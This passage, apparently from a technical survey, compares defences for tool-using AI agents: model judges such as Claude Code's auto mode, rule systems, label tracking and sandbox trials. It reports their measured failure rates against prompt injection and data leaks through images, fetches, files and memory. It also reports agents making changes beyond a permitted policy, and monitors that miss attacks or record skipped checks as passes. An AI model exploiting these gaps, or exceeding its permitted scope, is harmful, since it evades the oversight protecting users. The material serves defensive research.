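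Xu found that a check can also miss problems by not running. Across four samples of automatically built programs, checks that needed a working program did not run on 144 of 895 broken programs, compared with 1 of 972 acceptable ones. The system recorded each skipped check as a pass. Auto mode avoids this problem when the judge fails to answer, because it blocks the call, but the problem remains for calls that it never sends to the judge.

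Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April. They wrote 128 requests that were clear about the goal but often vague about its limits, such as a request to cancel "my stale job" when several jobs had similar names. A fixed policy defined which jobs, files or services the agent was allowed to touch. Of the agent's 253 changes, 142 went beyond that policy.

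| Changes considered | Miss rate | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that reached the judge | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The other 93 changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Ji and colleagues found that 51 of these were unsafe because the files recorded the state of running systems and were not ordinary source code. Anthropic exempts edits because programmers can inspect them later, but this reason is less convincing when an edit takes effect immediately.

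These rates are far worse than Anthropic's 17%, but the tests measured different things. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, while Anthropic collected cases from real work. Neither test measured how often users would encounter a miss. Ji and colleagues also excluded data exfiltration and tested the judge before the summer's improvements. Their result is still serious for vague requests, because the judge missed most unsafe changes and blocked nearly a third of the harmless ones it considered.

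A later study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks, 104 of which involved information leaks and 66 outbound network connections. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, and in 62.7% of another 102 in which a program destroyed a file as well as doing its stated job. The study used Claude Code's own rules but replaced the judge with an OpenAI model, so the results are better evidence about the design of auto mode than about Anthropic's model.

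### From verdicts to scores

A yes-or-no verdict hides the difference between a small risk of serious harm and a large risk of a minor inconvenience. Some researchers have therefore asked models to grade likelihood and severity. ToolEmu, from 2023, was an early example and a test environment rather than a permission system. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, describes how it works:

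1. The agent receives one of 144 tasks and a description of the tools it may use.
2. When the agent calls a tool, a second model invents a plausible result. No real tool runs.
3. When the agent finishes, another model reads the whole record and a list of possible risks for that task.
4. This model gives the agent separate scores for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

The safety score combines how likely harm was with how bad it would have been. If there was almost no chance of harm, the score is 3.

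| | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 2 | 1 |
| Likely | 1 | 0 |

ToolEmu grades a call by its outcome rather than its appearance. In one task, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible. The deletion command could look the same for temporary files and irreplaceable ones, but the simulated outcome would differ. In 2026, Plaut used ToolEmu to study training and found that all 19 open-weight models he tested typically acted at the first opportunity, without gathering information beforehand.

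The simulated outcome is only what the simulating model expects, as Wu and colleagues point out. A simulation of a post to the project page might include an email to a contractor if the tool's description mentions one. Otherwise, the model could only guess at the page's settings. ToolEmu is useful for finding the kinds of mistakes an agent makes, but its score for a simulated page is weak evidence about a particular company's real page.

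### Equal uncertainty and unequal consequences

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to use risk scores before an action runs. It starts with two calls, an easily repeated search and an irreversible transfer, that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. A system based only on uncertainty would treat them the same.

CASEL instead chooses the precaution with the lowest total cost:

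J(m) = γₘ · p · c + λ · k(m) + μ · q(m)

Here *m* is a precaution, such as verifying the call or asking a person. The system estimates *p*, the probability that the call is wrong, and *c*, the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term γₘ is the fraction of the risk that remains after the precaution. The terms *k*(*m*) and *q*(*m*) measure the computing and the people's time that the precaution requires, and λ and μ set how much these count.

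In the paper's simulation, verification leaves 42% of the risk, a sandbox trial leaves 15%, and human approval leaves 4%. The table below shows the costs for three calls with the same uncertainty, using the paper's cost figures, λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015. The consequence scores are invented, and the lowest cost in each row is in bold.

| Call, with *p* = 0.2 | Consequence *c* | Run directly | Verify | Try in a sandbox | Ask a person |
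|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | Not available | Not available |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** | Not available |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Not available | **0.06** |

For example, the cost of asking a person about the transfer is

0.04 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 2.2 + 0.015 × 0.65 ≈ 0.06

CASEL runs the search, tries the edit in a sandbox and asks a person about the transfer. Only some precautions are available for each call, because a sandbox is useful for a reversible change but cannot undo a completed payment.

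Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared CASEL with other methods in a simulation of 6,000 test tasks, each with 20 actions, and repeated it 20 times. All the methods in the table used the same amount of computation.

| How the system chose precautions | Tasks with a serious harmful effect | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty alone | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| By uncertainty multiplied by consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
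| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, with verification as the only precaution | 15.53% | 0% |

Considering consequences greatly reduced serious harm. The full formula did not prevent more serious harm than multiplying uncertainty by consequence, but it sent about 30% fewer actions to people for approval. Fewer prompts would help if people pay less attention after dozens of them, as Anthropic's testers did. However, the simulation assumed that approval removes 96% of the risk, while the testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

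The consequence score is also an estimate. CASEL multiplies a severity rating for the tool by a factor for the size of the action, such as the number of records or the amount of money. When the researchers halved the consequence estimates, serious harm rose from 7.02% to 18.8%. If a company rated its project-page tool before connecting the search assistant and never updated the rating, CASEL could similarly underestimate the consequences, because the formula can give more weight to a downstream effect only if the score includes it.

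### Risk in a model's internal state

Most judges read text, but Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to detect risk inside the acting model before it wrote a tool call. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. The researchers separated these into features that people can more easily interpret, then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. Some of the features that best indicated risk concerned passwords and logging in.

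The classifier was right for 90.3% of calls with GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5% with Gemma 3 27B, both open-weight models. But most calls were low risk, so overall accuracy is misleading.

| True risk of the call | Correct with GPT-OSS 20B | Correct with Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 of 876 | 807 of 870 |
| Medium | 24 of 42 | 21 of 45 |
| High | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

A classifier that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% and 86.7% of the time, about two points less than the real one, but it would have missed every high-risk call. The real classifier identified around 70% of them. Medium-risk calls were the hardest, and it classified about half of them correctly.

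That weakness matters here because the medium category covered limited acts of creating or writing something, which would probably include posting the weekly note. Keywords determined the categories, so the classifier learned to recognise types of action and not who would eventually read the result. An agent's activations also cannot contain a page setting the agent has never encountered. Internal signals might give early warning of a model's intentions, but they are a poor source of information about other people's software.

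### Effects the judge has no information about

The main objection to all these methods is that a judge can consider only the effects it has been told about or can infer. Anthropic acknowledged at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the judge may allow a risky action if it lacks context about the user's environment. Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a command meant to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The same command deletes only files that the computer can recreate in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a separate file defines what the "clean" step deletes.

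Apollo's results suggest that supplying more context can help. Wu and colleagues tested this more directly. They paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless program. They then gave the same model different information and recorded how often harm occurred and how often the model blocked the safe version.

| Information given to the judge | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
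|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the judge more dialogue reduced harm but made it block more harmless commands. It seems to have become more suspicious without getting much better at telling the harmful and harmless versions apart. Showing it predicted effects reduced harm further but left the false alarms unchanged, and only observed effects nearly eliminated them.

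Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper to observe the effects. It takes a snapshot of an isolated workspace and runs the command there before the agent receives any result. It then gives the judge a short report of changed files, attempted network connections and access to protected data. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. When Caper replaced the usual judge in Claude Code, with the same agent and judge models, the harm rate on the disguised tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

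This works well for effects inside the workspace, but sharing data often has effects elsewhere. Caper disconnects the trial from the network, so it can detect that a command tried to contact a server but not what the server would have done next. A trial run of the weekly post would show an attempted connection to the project page, but not the email to the contractor or the search assistant's new entry, because those happen only after the real post. The researchers also did not test attackers who adapt to the system.

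If the judge reads everything the agent has read, that context may include the source of a figure, but it may also include an attacker's instructions. Anthropic avoids some of this risk by having Claude Code supply facts such as the state of a repository to the judge separately. A company could also state in auto mode's settings that the project page emails a contractor, and the judge could take this into account as long as the statement remained accurate.

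Even with complete information, a model judge may not always reach the same decision. Willison remains unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is not deterministic, and would rather rely on a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. Such limits would behave consistently, but they could not distinguish the salary figure from the schedule. A model judge could make that distinction if it knew what the note contained and who could read the page.

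## The three approaches compared on the same cases

Several 2026 studies compared fixed rules, data labels and model judges on the same cases, usually two at a time. Most of the cases involve prompt injection, so the results show how often an attacker can misuse an agent but seldom who could read what the agent wrote.

### NeuroTaint, FIDES and a model judge

NeuroTaint is a taint-tracking program that looks for influence passing through a model as well as for copied text. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, introduced it in April. It examines the record of a finished run, so it can find a leak but cannot prevent one. It has three steps:

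1. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and labels text that came from outside. If the agent saves the text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the label with it.
2. When the agent calls a tool that counts as a sink, NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with the labelled text. It looks for markers it planted in the source, shared wording and similar meaning.
3. If nothing matches, NeuroTaint asks a model whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral placeholder in place of the outside text.

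In the third step, the model estimates whether there are implicit flows, such as a web page that makes the agent choose a different tool.

The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, using GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. In half of the scenarios, outside text is meant to reach or influence a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking system.

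| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios with a flow | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Influence on the agent's choice, with no copied text | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow between sessions or between agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| All scenarios without a flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Same topic as the source, but no flow | 14 | 14 | 9 |

These columns count flows, whether or not they caused harm. On two older benchmarks that count unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and FIDES were almost tied. NeuroTaint's advantage is therefore in tracing where an action came from.

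NeuroTaint's advantage may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Cai and colleagues designed both NeuroTaint and the benchmark, whose scenario types closely match NeuroTaint's steps. Their settings list a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control" policies, 0.95 instead of 0.60. If those policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, the stricter threshold would have reduced NeuroTaint's false alarms.

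The FIDES results also look odd. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. Under Costa and colleagues' cautious rule, a model's output inherits the labels of everything the model read, so a full version of FIDES should miss few flows within a single session. Its many false alarms are more typical of label tracking, because the same rule gives the output labels from text that had no real influence on it.

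The researchers then gave four models the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged and asked which actions to block. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly cleared all 16 false alarms but also cleared 8 real flows. GPT-4.1 mini cleared 61 real flows. Opus's reported detection rate of 89.5% counts as misses the 13 real flows that NeuroTaint didn't flag. No model reviewed the other 197 scenarios, so the study doesn't show how well a model would do without NeuroTaint.

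NeuroTaint's sinks include sending email, running code and writing files. It treats tools that fetch pages as sources only, and it doesn't count displaying an answer as a sink. Its results therefore don't cover leaks through images or web requests like those in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

### Rules against labels

Three studies ran both Progent, which uses rules, and CaMeL, which tracks labels, on AgentDojo. They are *SecureClaw* (2026), *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) and *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

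| Study and test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed or allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, AgentDojo | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Progent | 11.6% | 93.7% |
| | CaMeL | 0.7% | 31.0% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo with Qwen-3.8-27B | None | 48.0% | 62.6% |
| | Progent | 3.0% | 57.8% |
| | CaMeL | 0.3% | 35.1% |
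| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 100% | 73.8% |
| | Progent | 69.0% | 62.9% |
| | CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% |

In every pair, CaMeL stopped more attacks and Progent let the agent do more work. The sizes of the differences are hard to compare, because the studies count different things. *SecureClaw* counts all 629 attempted attacks and all 97 harmless tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded runs through Progent, using only attacks that had already worked and harmless tasks the agent had already finished. This makes both of Progent's percentages higher. Li and colleagues report the worst result among three types of attack.

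The results for GPT-5.6 Luna are especially uncertain. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also tested AgentDojo attacks on that model without a defence, and none succeeded in 160 runs of AgentDojo's office tasks. Li and colleagues, however, report success rates of 99% or more for all three attack types. Differences in how the researchers set up the agent or the attacks probably explain such a large gap.

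CaMeL's results also depend on its policies and the type of attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a rerun in which 138 of 141 injections of one type succeeded against one model with CaMeL's policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In *ToolFence* (2026), no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL with Qwen3-Max, but 35.2% of attacks spread over many steps did, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

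Label tracking may reduce task success less for newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models it tested. CaMeL was also slower than Progent in Sequeira and Iqbal's test, where an average run took 26.6 seconds with CaMeL and 4.3 with Progent.

Li and colleagues' system, PACE, allows a cleaner comparison because its two checks can be switched on separately. One traces paths from protected or untrusted data to a risky call, much like taint tracking. The other is closer to a fixed rule and compares a call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request. On 198 AgentDojo cases, attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time without either check, and each check alone reduced this to zero. The agent completed 76.8% of its tasks with neither check, 64.6% with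 only the effect check, and 13.6% with only path tracking.

### Rules against a judge

Sequeira and Iqbal also tested a model judge alone on their own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, which they used for Progent as well.

| Defence | Attacks missed | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 2.3% | 69.2% |
| Judge with tuned instructions | 4.6% | 98.0% |
| Same judge model with basic instructions | 24.5% | 82.0% |

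The tuned judge seems the best compromise, but the researchers warn that its result comes from favourable conditions. With basic instructions, the same model missed about five times as many attacks. Progent was at a disadvantage because it used one policy for each agent rather than one for each task.

In this benchmark, some users ask the agent to email a woman called Lily, so her address has to be on the allow-list. In another run, the user asks the agent only to delete a calendar event, but an attacker injects an instruction to send Lily a message the attacker wrote. A rule based only on the address has to allow both emails or block both, whereas a judge can compare each email with the user's request.

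Judges take more time and computing power to run than rules. In Sequeira and Iqbal's test, each decision took 1.2 seconds. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that two defences that call a guard model around each tool interaction roughly quadrupled the number of tokens the agent used on programming tasks.

### A test with changing recipients

Kravchenko and colleagues came closer to addressing who eventually reads the data. Their system, APPA, labels data with its permitted readers and can look up a group's current members. They compared it with two set-ups that used Microsoft's published FIDES tools. In one small test, each system handled 30 deliveries to people who should not receive a record and 30 to people who should.

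All three systems withheld the 30 forbidden deliveries. APPA completed 24 of the 30 permitted ones, while both FIDES set-ups blocked all of them because their policies did not link each record to its own recipients. The usefulness of the same method can therefore depend on whether it has an accurate list of readers.

In a larger set of 20 office tasks, including one about mailing-list membership, APPA completed 87% to 91% of runs and no attack succeeded. The FIDES set-ups completed 36% to 46% of runs, and 26% to 35% of attacks on them succeeded. The researchers designed these tasks around APPA's features, and their FIDES policies left out several of the rules the tasks required, so the comparison is mostly evidence about those policies.

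### The project page under each approach

None of these studies tested a case quite like the project page, so applying the three approaches to it illustrates them but isn't evidence of how well they work. Suppose the weekly note contains the team's schedule, which only the 8 members may read, and an image whose address includes part of the schedule.

**A destination rule** that lists the page as approved would allow the note, unless the rule's author knew about the contractor and the 400 employees and required approval for every post. OpenAI's public-address rule could catch the image without information about the server's owner, if it ran before the agent saved the note.

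**A label check** would also allow the note, unless its list of the page's readers included the contractor and everyone who uses the search assistant. With that list, it would block the schedule but still allow a note about moving desks. To catch the image, the label would have to stay attached to the schedule when it was put into the address, and the check would have to count the image server's operator as a reader.

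**A model judge** would probably allow the note, although it might detect the schedule in the image's address, which is part of the call. It would need a description of the page's subscription and search index to identify the other readers, and it would need to be told that the schedule is confidential, since schedules often aren't.

### What each route requires

The same facts matter for the other ways data can leave an agent. In the table, "no test" means none of the studies discussed so far measured that combination.

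| Route | Fixed rule | Label check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Needs to know whether each image address is already public. OpenAI has given no success rates. | Needs labels on the text in each address, and the server's operator as a reader. APPA's tests covered answers to users, but not image loading. | Needs the answer before it appears on screen. No test. |
| Fetch | Needs to know whether the exact address is already public. OpenAI has given no success rates. | Needs labels on the text in the address, and the site's operator as a reader. No test of ordinary page fetches. | Needs the address and the origin of its contents. Anthropic tested attempts to send data out. |
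| Saved file | Needs to know what software will process the file and whether the file has outside links. No test. | Needs everyone who can open the file, and any server the processing software contacts. NeuroTaint's tests covered the writing but not the processing. | Needs to know what other software will do with the file. Caper's tests covered effects inside a workspace only. |
| Public write | Needs the page's current audience. Progent's tests covered attackers' requests, not audiences. | Needs the page's readers and the permitted readers of each input. FlowSeal's tests covered shared pages. | Needs the audience and which facts are private. Apollo's tests included repository visibility. |
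| Later retrieval | Needs to know who can retrieve the text. No test. | Needs labels that stay with the saved text. NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 flows between sessions or agents. | Needs the origin of the saved text. No test of a judge alone. |

Where tests exist, most stop when the tool call finishes. They show whether a check detected private data being written to a file or page, but not whether it accounted for who could read the data afterwards.

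### Where the check belongs

Li and colleagues argue that the check belongs in the agent's permission system, just before a tool runs, because at that point the system has the exact call, the user's request and a record of what the agent has read, and can still stop the call. Reviewing a tool in advance isn't enough. They give the example of an email tool that sends whatever text the model supplies. Its code is the same whether its written instructions ask for a standard message or a copy of a password.

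Invariant Labs reached a similar conclusion about GitHub's connector. Anthropic's judge also missed fewer attacks once the permission system supplied more context, including whether a repository is public.

The other view is that the component that displays, fetches or stores the data should do the check, because some leaks never pass through the permission system. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a system that checks only tool calls. The success rate of attacks that needed no tool call fell from 41.0% to 30.2%, a much smaller drop than for direct attacks overall. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the system had allowed no calls that changed anything. Sequeira and Iqbal also exclude attacks on an agent's text answers from their system's scope.

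Many vendors have put their fixes in these components, such as OpenAI's address check and Salesforce's Trusted URLs. But vendors may choose such fixes because they are quick, so their popularity is weak evidence that these components are the best place for a check.

Fixes to components also have to be repeated, as the second leak through Bing showed. A component may be unable to distinguish an address that contains a secret from one that contains an ordinary product number, because it doesn't have the agent's history.

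Kravchenko and colleagues provide some evidence about checking the final answer. One of their FIDES set-ups tracked labels but did not check the path from the agent's memory to the user. When the prompt encouraged agents to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against this set-up. None succeeded against APPA, which treats the answer as a sink. But under ordinary prompts, APPA completed 71 of 150 memory tasks, while the FIDES set-up completed all 150. More than half of APPA's failures came from three tasks whose scoring required an exact phrase, so the real loss from the extra protection was probably smaller.

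The evidence favours using both the permission system and the page's software, because they have different information. The permission system can track which data went into the weekly note, and the page's software has the current list of subscribers, including any who join after the agent posts the note.

### Designs that combine approaches

Several published systems already combine rules, labels and models. An important difference is how much they let the model decide.

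Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry uses a model as a judge only in the last step. A small classifier first examines where each argument came from and how the call fits the agent's usual behaviour. The system checks unclear calls against an allow-list of known values from trusted sources, and the judge decides the rest. On the researchers' own benchmark, only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge. The system allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. Its main weakness is that it relies on the acting model to report the origin of each argument. The software checks these reports against the source text, but the researchers acknowledge that some errors can remain.

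APPA lets a model or a person approve an exception to its label rules. The approval covers one exact call and must stay within limits set in advance, so a mistaken approval does not loosen the rules for later calls. FlowSeal gives its model more power to release data, although Shim and colleagues define a "safe" message as one unrelated in meaning to every protected record.

*SafeFlow* (2026) uses models earlier, to describe the agents' intentions and reconstruct how information moved between the agents. Fixed rules then determine whether the action is allowed. The rules always give the same result for the same reconstruction, but the models may produce a different reconstruction each time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) relies more on written rules. One rule blocks an email if both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. No attack succeeded,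 but the researchers ran only five trials of each set-up.

PACE combines its path and effect checks with a step that can restore a call that path tracking blocked but the user's request permits. This step recovers much of the work that path tracking prevents. On the 198 AgentDojo cases, the full system completed 67.2% of tasks, compared with 13.6% for path tracking alone. But once a call is restored, PACE no longer guarantees that protected data can't reach it along a recorded path. The result still depends on whether the permissions describe everyone who will receive the data.
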